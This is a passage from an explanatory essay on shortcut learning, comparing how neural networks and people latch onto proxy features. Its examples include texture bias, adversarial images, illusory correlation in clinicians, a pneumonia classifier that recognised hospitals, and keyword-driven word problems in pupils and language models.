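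People also settle on one feature and miss a better one, so this failing isn't peculiar to networks. But the feature people settled on depended mostly on their prior preferences and how much they could remember, and much less on the statistics of the task than the network's choice did. Readiness to use whatever predicts best made the network the better learner on these pictures, but it also leads a network to rely on the grass in photographs of cows.

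### A lifetime of seeing as training data

However, the participants' preference for shape may itself come from statistics they learned long before the experiment. They were adults who had spent decades in a world where shape is a very good guide to what a thing is. Malhotra and colleagues accept this possibility and cite work in which intensive teaching of new categories produced a preference for shape in very young children.

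Malhotra and colleagues found that the network didn't keep a preference for shape. They repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 trained on restyled ImageNet photographs, in which surface texture no longer predicts the category. This network did use shape more, but it relied on the second feature once that became the better predictor, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last.

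This answer has three weaknesses. First, the frozen layers must still have carried information about colour and location, or the last layer could not have used it. Training on restyled photographs had added shape without removing this other information, whereas a human childhood may add shape and remove the rest. Second, the network went over its 2,000 pictures until it stopped improving, while people saw only a few hundred, and Malhotra and colleagues allow that some people might switch features with much more training. Third, it is doubtful that the network ever had the human preference for shape. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2024) cites evidence that networks trained on restyled photographs still can't process the overall shape of an object.

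Another approach is to make training more like childhood. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks come to recognise things by shape when their training follows the course of human visual development. This supports half of the reply, since it shows that the right kind of experience can produce a preference for shape. The other half is whether that preference would survive in a task that rewards something else, which could be tested by putting such a network through the five-category task.

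Jarvers and Neumann tested whether networks can't use shape or just don't. In one of their image sets, wide rectangles were red or blue and tall ones were green or magenta, so either shape or colour was enough to separate the two classes. Four widely used networks learned the task perfectly, then scored 50%, no better than chance, on grey rectangles. When Jarvers and Neumann swapped the colours between the classes, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Small convolutional networks trained only on grey shapes learned them almost perfectly, though some other designs could not, so most of the neglect of shape came from relying on colour as a shortcut rather than from an inability to learn shape.

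Jarvers and Neumann trace networks' neglect of shape to how training works. A training step that changes the response to one image also changes the response to images the network treats as similar. Images similar in colour mostly belong to the same class, so the steps add up, but images similar in shape mostly do not. Colour therefore gets ahead early and outcompetes shape. When Jarvers and Neumann reduced this mutual reinforcement, networks did learn shape. Their explanation does not involve limited memory, which Malhotra and colleagues think guides which features people pick up.

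### Texture bias since 2019

The idea that networks classify images by texture where people use shape became well known in 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classify these images by outline. ResNet-50 classifies them by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Training on restyled photographs made networks rely more on shape, and the 2019 team concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and not from the design of the networks.

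Their test became the standard way to measure the bias. The score is

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

where the two counts are the images a network classifies by shape and by texture. Images that it classifies as something else drop out of the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show how misleading this can be. A network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% has the same score as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. A network's score can also rise because it has become worse at textures.

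The usual scoring also counts only a few of the possible labels. If a network's first answer is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but rabbit isn't on the list, its answer is scored as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

People also struggle with the images. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the 2019 images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture. People may therefore favour shape on this test partly because they can't make out the textures. Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 clearer images, on which agreement rose to 0.98 on shape and 0.80 on texture. On these images, convolutional networks identified 46%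 of the shapes and 63% of the textures. That gap doesn't measure a preference by itself, because the shapes and textures come from different categories, but the 46% shows that ordinary networks recognise many shapes.

In the 2019 images, the misleading texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that erasing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled photographs did. Erasing it should hardly have mattered if the score reflected how a network handles shape.

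*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision encoders (networks that turn a picture into numbers for other programs to use) still rely mostly on texture when texture and shape conflict, while encoders trained with guidance from language rely markedly more on shape. This comparison also sets the shape of one category against the texture of another, so some of Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to it. The 2019 finding still describes ordinary image classifiers, but the strength of the texture bias depends on the training, and nobody has a reliable figure for it.

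### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied features that, unlike textures, people mostly can't see. These are the faint marks that cameras and compression software leave in the pixels. The marks correlate with what a picture shows, for mundane reasons. For example, among some 40 million captioned web images that still carried their camera data, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

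To test whether networks exploit such marks, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and linked each category to one of them. They varied the strength of the link, from settings chosen at random to the same setting for every picture in a category. The stronger the link, the more accurately a simple classifier could predict the compression setting from the network's internal representation. The network also got better at classifying test photographs compressed in the same way as the training ones. With the strongest links, it got noticeably worse at classifying the original photographs, as expected if it had learned to use compression as a shortcut.

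As a further check, they classified each picture by finding the labelled pictures most similar to it. In one arrangement, the labelled pictures of the right category shared its compression setting, and in the other, those of the wrong categories did. The gap in accuracy between the two arrangements measures how much compression interferes with recognising the content, and it also grew with the strength of the tie.

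Natural associations are much weaker than these artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between category and JPEG setting is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression, but their training also differed in small ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better comparison used three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, chosen so that the association between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. The camera interfered most with the network trained on the set with the strongest association and tended to interfere least with the one trained on the set with the weakest.

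The problem can be at least partly fixed. Blurring images, shifting their colours and turning some of them grey during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. Removing the traces of compression from a finished network also made it less sensitive to other traces. But a tester has to suspect the cue first, and people are unlikely to notice this one.

### Images made to fool networks

Features too faint to notice can still affect people a little. The evidence comes from adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misclassify them. The usual method works out how each pixel would have to change to make a chosen wrong category more probable, then makes those changes in small steps, limiting how much any pixel can change overall. A network may then call an elephant a clock, while people see an elephant with some harmless noise. One proposed explanation is that the changes act on proxy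 features, and people might be sensitive to those too.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images intended to fool ten convolutional networks at once. They showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, and asked the viewers to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. For comparison they turned the added pattern upside down before applying it, which keeps the noise but breaks its fit with the picture. The proper patterns fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, and the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. (They had also removed photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of those showed dogs and the viewers might have gone by the lawn.)

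Most people made more mistakes with the unflipped patterns than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and puts the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations.

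Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the patterns simply covered up useful details by including trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they showed an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and let people answer only "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, which lost detail alone wouldn't produce. However, the typical image in this experiment didn't fool anyone who had time to look.

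Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong category, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Neither version contained a cat, so people couldn't choose based on what the photograph showed. With changes of at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in question on 52% of trials, where chance was 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images did so on 85.3%. Larger changes affected people more, but across this and two similar experiments the average was still only about 3 to 7 points above chance.

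The altered images do influence people, and in the same direction as networks. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this to subtle regularities in natural images that both people and networks have learned, rather than to a similarity between convolutional networks and the brain. Their best evidence is a comparison with a self-attention network, which relates every part of a picture to every other and is less closely modeled on biology. People found images altered using this network more convincing than those altered using a convolutional network, by 0.91 standard deviations. The alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the self-attention network relied slightly more on shape, with a score of 46.9% against 41.7%.

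### Guessing what the network answered

Other adversarial images are patterns that look like nothing in particular, yet networks classify them with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the network's answers. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. In a harder version, all 48 labels appeared at once, and 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. When they asked people "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the network's answer, the figure was 90%.

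Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results. A figure of 90% is the share of people who beat chance, and with 48 labels a person beats chance by matching the network on just 2 images out of 48. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. By this method about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. The average share of images on which people and the network gave the same label is much lower:

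| Task | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of 8 static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |

Agreement on 10% of images is still about five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that this agreement came largely from a subset of the images. The image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one, and some others shared a colour or a curve with the network's category. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance.

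Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had been making educated guesses from such superficial features. The network had classified one image, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. People can pick "volcano" from a set of random labels by elimination, so the researchers offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve equally well. Across ten images tested this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations). With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time (1.54 standard deviations). The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence.

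The choice of image mattered as much. For each category, Dujmović and colleagues took two patterns that the network classified with equal confidence, one that people had rated most like the category and one they had rated least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first kind and below chance on the second. When the researchers generated their own static-like images by a standard method, agreement was at chance overall, and no single image produced agreement above chance.

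Dujmović and colleagues accept that people are sensitive to some of the same superficial features as networks, and that the small effect in the briefly flashed photographs is real. In their last experiment, they compared that overlap with the overlap among networks, using 20 images on which at least nine of ten convolutional networks gave the same confident answer. They again offered people labels that fitted the visible features. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they weren't answering at random.

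## Expert judgement and craft without a theory

The people who learned Malhotra and colleagues' invented categories had never seen such figures before. Experts have years of experience with real cases, yet some have learned to see a link that isn't there, and others rely on useful features without knowing why they work.

### Signs in drawings and handwriting

In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, a patient draws a person and a clinician reads the drawing for signs of the patient's personality and troubles. By the 1960s many studies had found that these signs didn't predict diagnoses, but clinicians went on using them. To find out why, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians in 1967 which features of a drawing went with which problems, and the answers agreed closely. According to *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2021), 91%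 of the clinicians linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness and 82% linked a large head with intelligence.

The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had paired the drawings and statements so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any problem. The students, who didn't know the test, reported the same links as the clinicians had. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation. The term also covers overestimating a real link or getting its direction wrong.

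King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, note that the effect was just as large when students went through the drawings once a day for three days, or studied each one for as long as they liked. Ruscio (2006), in *The Clinician as Subject*, describes a version in which suspicious people were *less* likely to draw large eyes, but participants still reported learning that suspicious people were more likely to.

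In 1969 the Chapmans found the same thing with the Rorschach inkblot test and male homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Clinicians named signs that had an obvious verbal connection with homosexuality but no statistical one, and mostly overlooked less obvious signs that earlier research had supported. This resembles cue competition, except that the winning cue predicted nothing. In *Test results are what you think they are*, Chapman and Chapman (1982) suggest that clinicians who use such projective tests may project their own assumptions onto the patient.

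King and Koehler used handwriting to study where such assumptions come from. Graphologists claim to read personality from handwriting, and employers, especially in France, have paid them to assess job applicants. A review of more than 200 studies estimated the correlation between handwriting and personality at 0.12, and that estimate is generous.

King and Koehler made up personality profiles and paired them at random with 40 handwriting samples. They gave 78 students a casebook of these pairs, which presented each profile as a description of the writer. After 15 minutes with the casebook, the students judged 84 possible links, such as whether people with large handwriting were modest or egotistical. None of the students knew what graphologists say about these features, but they agreed with the graphologists on all six links that King and Koehler had taken from handbooks.

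Another 80 students, who heard nothing about handwriting, rated how similar in meaning pairs of words like "large" and "egotistical" were. These ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the judged links. King and Koehler had also made a second casebook with every profile reversed, so that the most modest writers became the most egotistical. Students' judgments of the two casebooks correlated at 0.83, whereas they would have been opposite or unrelated if students had relied on the cases.

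Students might have seen no links at all and felt obliged to report some. So King and Koehler built near-perfect correlations, between 0.95 and 0.98, into new casebooks and gave them to 58 other students. Some of the correlations matched graphologists' claims and others were the opposite. The table shows some of the average judgments, on a scale from −4 to 4 where positive numbers mean agreement with the casebook.

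| Handwriting | Trait judged | Casebook agreed with graphologists | Casebook contradicted them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Modest or egotistical | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Compact | Introverted or extroverted | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| Ascending | Optimistic or pessimistic | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Fast | Cautious or impulsive | 2.14 | −1.55 |

The students could find a strong correlation when it matched what the words suggested. When it didn't, most of their judgments were close to zero, and for writing speed they got the direction wrong. In one casebook the fastest writers were the most cautious, yet students reported that fast writers were impulsive. Speed and impulsiveness were the pair most strongly associated in meaning. Speed was also one of the features that judges agreed on least, which left more room for interpretation.

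### Why the cases don't correct the belief

To find out whether a sign goes with a problem, a clinician needs four numbers. Suppose 90 patients have made drawings:

| | Unusual eyes | Ordinary eyes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious | 10 | 20 |
| Not suspicious | 20 | 40 |

A third of the suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, and so did a third of the others. The difference between the proportions is 10/30 − 20/60 = 0, so unusual eyes are unrelated to suspiciousness in these patients. But the clinician can remember ten suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, and Watts and colleagues report that people rely mostly on such cases. Even someone who more carefully adds up the patients who fit the belief (10 + 40) and those who don't (20 + 20) will find 50 against 40, and may wrongly conclude there is a link.

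Doherty's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarises an experiment by Arkes and Harkness on how people judge whether two things are related when they have to remember the cases. Of the 33 people whose method the researchers could identify, 13 went by the number of cases in which both things occurred, and only five compared proportions. In another experiment Doherty describes, people chose which of two data sets showed the stronger correlation. They were right 60% of the time overall, compared with 50% by chance, and 73% of the time when they had expected no relation.

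Relying on expectations often makes sense when there is little data. But the expectation about the drawings had no good basis, and students kept to it even when the data were clear. Training doesn't necessarily help. Watts and colleagues describe a study by Dowling and Graham that used the scales of a long personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Ten descriptions of behaviour appeared equally often with every scale. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. The course may have taught them the associations between the words more thoroughly. However, the study tested students, so its results may not apply to experienced clinicians.

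### The classifier that recognised the hospital

A pneumonia classifier made a different mistake. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health's Clinical Center. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the Clinical Center scans. A network also correctly identified which hospital a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. It may have used the metal marker that technicians put on the patient to show left and right, which differs between hospitals.

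Zech and colleagues scored the classifiers by how often they rated a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.93 on new scans from the same two and 0.82 on scans from a third, in Indiana. The 0.82 is imprecise because only about 40 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, and the patients may have differed in other ways. Even without the Indiana scans, the first test shows how much a classifier could gain by recognising the hospital. Rating every Mount Sinai scan above every scan from the other hospital, regardless of what the lungs look like, scores 0.86 on that test.

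The network used the hospital as a proxy feature, relying on a correlation in its data. The unusual eyes in the drawings predicted nothing, so they weren't a proxy feature. The clinicians and students inferred a correlation from what the words meant to them.

The two errors need different tests. Anyone with a set of ordinary drawings and diagnoses could have caught the clinicians' error by counting. The same check would have confirmed the classifier's rule, because the rule worked at those two hospitals. Only a test on data from a different setting, such as scans from another hospital, could expose the fault.

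### Letter strings and hidden rules

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published experiments on what people learn from examples without trying to find a rule. He asked them to memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules had produced the strings. Afterwards he told them there were rules, but not what they were, and asked which new strings followed them. People were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although they could say little about the rules. Reber took this as unconscious learning of the structure behind the strings. Psychologists call the task artificial grammar learning.

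A smaller grammar than Reber's makes it easy to see another explanation. Suppose a string can take either of two forms:

- T, then any number of Ps, then X, then S;
- V, then any number of Xs, then P, then S.

The learner memorises TXS, TPPXS, VPS and VXXPS. The learner can reject TSXP without any idea of the two forms, because the pairs TS and SX never appeared in the examples. TPS is harder to reject because both of its pairs, TP and PS, are familiar. It breaks the rule that a string starting with T must have an X before the S, but a learner who relies on pairs will accept it.

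Familiar pairs are thus a proxy for following the rules, and strings like TPS are a shifted test. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau compared the two explanations in 1990. In one experiment, people who had studied only pairs of letters judged whole strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. In another, people noticed forbidden pairs more easily than permitted pairs that were in the wrong place. People could also recognise which pairs they had seen, and this was enough to account for their judgments. Much of what had looked like unconscious knowledge of a grammar was therefore fairly ordinary memory for fragments.

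Fragments can't explain everything people learn, because Reber reported in 1969 that people could transfer some of their learning to strings that used the same rules with different letters, where none of the old pairs appear. One likely explanation is that people also notice repetitions. In the small grammar, PP and XX come in the middle of a string, never at the end, and a learner can recognise that pattern whatever letters are used. Rebecca Gómez and colleagues found in 2000 that transfer depended on such repetitions, which would make them another partial cue, though a more abstract one than a list of pairs.

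The closest machine comparison is a small recurrent network, which reads a string one letter at a time and carries some information forward. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans and colleagues trained one to predict the next letter in strings from Reber's grammar. It distinguished grammatical strings from random ones without error, but it had trained on 60,000 strings, whereas Reber's participants had memorised about 20. Most random strings are also easy to reject because they contain a forbidden pair of letters. Strings made only of permitted pairs would be a harder test for the network, as they were for people.

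The participants couldn't state the rules, but that doesn't show they were following them unconsciously, especially since people are often mistaken about their own reasons. They scored 79%, but they could have sorted most of the strings by recognizing familiar fragments.

### How to sex a chick

Chick sexing is often cited as an example of knowledge that nobody can put into words. Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to separate female chicks from males on the first day, when they look alike. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and glance inside, and the best sort about a thousand chicks an hour with very few mistakes. According to legend, they can't say what they look at, and beginners learn only by guessing while a master tells them whether they are right.

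Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks over 50 years. From this they worked out short instructions on where to look for a small bump and what shape to expect. The bump is usually convex in males and flat or concave in females.

In a test published in 1987, people with no experience judged 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult ones, and got about 60% right. After reading the instruction, they got 84%. A small group of professional sexers scored about 72% on the same photographs. The correlation between which photographs the novices got right and which the experts got right also rose from 0.21 to 0.82, as one would expect if the novices were now using much the same feature as the experts.

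This doesn't make the novices experts, because the test used photographs and sexers work with live birds, which they can turn and press. The professionals scored 72% on these photographs, far below their accuracy at work. The novices also had time to think about each picture. Sexers probably spend their years of practice learning to handle the bird, work fast and recognize the exceptions. But the main cue was easy to describe, and an expert could describe it when asked the right questions.

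The bump is a rudimentary male organ, so its shape depends on the chick's sex in a way that an X-ray marker does not depend on pneumonia. The instructed novices could apply the cue without knowing this. They could explain a judgment by pointing at the bump, but they couldn't have said why the bump differs between the sexes or predicted which chicks would be exceptions.

Networks can also detect sex from features that nobody had described. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the retina, and it distinguished men from women with a score of 0.97 on the scale used for the pneumonia classifier. Eye specialists knew of no cue that would let them do this. Researchers can't interview a network as they could Carlson, so they have to search for the feature themselves. Until they find it, they can judge how far to trust the network only by its results with new patients,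 clinics and cameras.

### Better wheels without better theories

The people who discovered the bump that chick sexers look for knew what it was. Some anthropologists think that many useful techniques developed without even that much insight. On this view, people copied what worked, kept small improvements and ended up with well-designed bows and boats that no individual could have explained. Others give more weight to people's ability to reason about causes.

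Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the first view in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Participants tried to get the wheel to the bottom as quickly as possible by repositioning the weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it takes less turning force to start spinning. Weights further out on the top and right-hand spokes raise the centre of mass and shift it forward, which gives the wheel a better start. But moving a weight outwards also increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

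Seventy students in Lille formed 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in the chain. Participants' pay depended partly on how well the next person did. After their five attempts, participants took a test of understanding in which they saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. Random guessing among the three answers would give an average of 3.3 right.

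| | First in the chain | Fifth in the chain | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on the last attempt, metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
| Score on the ten pairs | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

The speeds are low because the wheel rolled on its thin axle and took nearly half a minute to cover the track. By the fifth participant, chains had made about 70% of the possible improvement. Speed rose by 5.4 metres per hour per generation, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.0. The test score changed by −0.04 per generation, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.25. Later participants built much better wheels than the first ones, but their test scores showed no better understanding of how the wheels worked.

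### What happened when people passed on theories

Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which participants also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next person, in up to 340 characters. Passing on theories made no clear difference to the wheel's speed. Understanding again barely changed, though the last participants in these chains did slightly better than those in the first set.

The theories did affect what people tried. Of the 56 participants who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 a theory about the centre of mass, and only 6 received both ideas. The other 18 got theories that mentioned neither. People who inherited the inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. In the test they did better on inertia than people without a theory, and worse on the centre of mass. People who inherited the centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern.

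This is probably because they stopped building the wheels that would have taught them the rest. A person who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. Derex and colleagues checked this among participants who had inherited no theory. Those who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, while those who built only unbalanced wheels understood the centre of mass better. These comparisons weren't part of the planned analysis and some of the groups were small, but the two results are consistent with each other.

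The result resembles blocking, except that in blocking the learner meets the second cue. Here, the theory kept people from producing the cases they could have learned from. Both theories were true, which makes the result more awkward than if a false theory had misled people.

### Is technical reasoning still needed?

Olivier Morin and the psychologist François Osiurak's group have both replied that technical reasoning still matters. The original experiment gives them some support. The students favoured wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or the upper right, which are sensible places for it, and they scored above chance in the test. A whole chain made only 25 attempts, about 0.1% of the possible arrangements of the weights, so good guesses about where to start must have saved a lot of time. Derex and colleagues themselves say that this ability to limit the search certainly sped up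 the improvement. A useful comparison would be a chain in which a computer made random changes and kept the better wheel each time. If it improved as fast as the students did, their intuitions would matter less than they seem to.

Understanding also had little chance to build up over a chain, because every participant started afresh with two examples and five attempts. People late in a chain inherited two fast wheels, which may have been quite alike, and a person learns little from two fast wheels about what makes a wheel slow.

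In a partial replication that Osiurak and colleagues published in 2021, understanding did increase as the wheel improved. This contradicts the main claim of Derex and colleagues' study, but the two studies' results may be closer than their conclusions. The upper end of Derex and colleagues' interval is 0.25 of a point per generation, or one point over the four steps from the first participant to the fifth. With 14 chains and ten questions, they couldn't have ruled out a modest gain. Their results show that the wheel can improve a lot with little or no improvement in understanding, but not that it would have improved if the participants had understood nothing.

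### When nobody knows why it works

The wheel-builders and the pneumonia classifier both got good results without a correct account of what produced them. Training a network resembles a chain of wheel-builders, because it keeps small changes that improve the score and requires no theory of why they help. But the students selected wheels by timing them on the track, which directly measured the speed they wanted to improve. The classifier was selected for agreement with the diagnoses at two hospitals, which a rule could achieve without using how the lungs looked.

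An unexplained practice can therefore be reliable, and demanding a theory before using it would mean giving up a lot of useful craft. But the practice may fail when conditions change. On a much longer track, a good start would presumably matter less and low inertia more. A participant who had only copied a fast wheel would have no reason to think the weights needed moving.

In some flocks, hatchery workers can sex chicks by their wing feathers, which are longer in females on the first day. This works because a gene for slow feather growth lies on the Z chromosome, of which hens have one and cocks two. If a breeder mates fast-feathering cocks with slow-feathering hens, the daughters get their only Z from the father and feather fast, while the sons also get the mother's gene and feather slowly. If the breeder mates purebred slow-feathering cocks with fast-feathering hens, all the chicks feather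 slowly, and workers can't use the wings to tell the sexes apart. A worker who had handled only chicks from the first cross could have an excellent record and, without knowing about the gene, no reason to ask about the parents of the next flock.

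## Right answers without understanding in school and in benchmarks

A hatchery worker's record depends on which chickens the breeder happens to cross, while in school, teachers and textbook writers choose the cases, which are rather alike. A typical word problem has an answer and gives the numbers needed to reach it, with few others, so pupils can score well by combining the numbers in whatever way looks likely. Language models (networks trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions) learn from many similar problems.

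### How old is the captain?

Around 1980, a team at the IREM in Grenoble, a French institute for mathematics teaching, told 97 pupils aged about seven to nine that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. The team reports in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* that 76 of the pupils calculated an age from the two numbers.

The team then gave similar problems to 13 more classes. Each problem ended with a question about what the pupils thought of it, which gave them a chance to object.

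| Response | Aged about 7–9 | Aged about 9–11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated an age, no doubt expressed | 127 | 23 |
| Calculated an age but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Said that nobody could answer the question | 20 | 74 |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Left the sheet blank | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 171 | 118 |

So 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones calculated an age.

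The pupils paid some attention to the story. One pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, divided and got 25. The pupil told the interviewer that adding gives 130 and subtracting gives 120, which are both rather old, whereas 25 is all right. In one class of 28, nine pupils said they couldn't tell a captain's age from the number of sheep on his boat, but then worked out that a teacher with seven rows of four tables was 28. One of them found the second problem "less silly" than the first. Classrooms do have both teachers and tables, and 28 is a believable age for a teacher.

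In the pupils' textbooks, combining the numbers into a believable answer nearly always worked. The Grenoble team found one book that said French armies had won 624 victories in 26 years and asked how many battles that made each year. Another described a boy 1.60 metres tall who climbed on a table so that his head was level with the place for a nail, 2.45 metres up, and asked for the height of the table. Wondering whether the situation made sense did not help a pupil answer. The captain problem tests the habit of combining numbers under changed conditions, because its numbers do not lead to the answer.

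### 31 remainder 12

The same habit can spoil a sensible problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, asked 13-year-olds how many buses an army needs to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Dividing gives 31 full buses with 12 soldiers left over, so the army needs 32. The results, published in 1983, were roughly these:

| Answer | Share of pupils |
| --- | --- |
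| 32 | 23% |
| 31 remainder 12 | 29% |
| 31 | 18% |
| Something else, mostly from a faulty calculation | 30% |

About 70% did the division correctly, but only a third of those gave the right number of buses. Pupils that age have done many division exercises in which "31 remainder 12" would have earned full marks.

Thomas DeFranco and Frances Curcio checked in 1997 whether pupils didn't know what to do with a remainder. They gave 20 sixth-graders a similar bus problem in a school setting, and only two answered sensibly. Later, they had the same pupils telephone to order minivans for a class outing, and 16 ordered a sensible number. The study was small and the two tasks were worded differently, but the gap in results is large. Most of these pupils knew how to handle a remainder but didn't use that knowledge on the school problem.

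### When "more" means subtract

Some pupils learn, from a teacher or on their own, to look for keywords. "Altogether" and "more" mean add, and "fewer" and "left" mean subtract. Take this problem:

Alice has 5 apples. Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. How many apples does Bob have?

Alice has 5 apples, which is 3 more than Bob has. A pupil who follows the keyword rule sees "more" and adds, giving Bob 8 apples. The pupil needs to notice that "more" describes Alice and the question is about Bob, so Bob has 5 − 3 = 2. If the problem said "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" instead, the keyword rule would give the right answer without this reasoning. Mary Hegarty and colleagues found in 1995 that weaker solvers often went straight from words and numbers to a calculation, while better solvers built a mental picture of the situation.

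Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested whether models find the same versions of a problem difficult as children do. They wrote new problems in pairs, 500 pairs for each test, that differed in one respect known to matter to children:

- whether the keyword suggests the right operation;
- whether one person gives something to another, or the problem only compares what two people have (children find comparisons harder);
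- whether the sum involves carrying or borrowing a digit.

They gave them to models of 2023 and early 2024, with and without a prompt to work step by step. These are two of the results with that prompt, with the version that is easier for children first:

| What makes it harder for children | LLaMA2 70B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading keyword | 82.8% → 61.4% | 90.4% → 72.4% |
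| Comparing instead of giving | 99.0% → 76.2% | 99.2% → 91.4% |
| Carrying or borrowing | 97.0% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

Across all models and prompts, a misleading keyword significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of 23 tests. Working step by step made most models more accurate but also widened the accuracy gap caused by the keyword. Whether the arithmetic required carrying made a significant difference in only one of 23 tests.

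The models showed no carry effect. Psychologists attribute the effect in people partly to limited working memory, and models may have no similar limit. Opedal and colleagues think the training data are the most likely cause of the other two effects. In three public collections of word problems, they found 18 comparison problems, 15 with helpful wording and 3 with misleading wording, and an estimated 260 problems about giving. The keyword rule would get the 15 helpful ones right, so a learner could rely on it for a long time. But 18 problems is a very small sample, and nobody outside the companies that made the models knows exactly what they were trained on. Opedal and colleagues also had no scores from children on the same problems, so they can say that the other two effects exist in both children and models, but not that they are equally strong.

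### Five small kiwis

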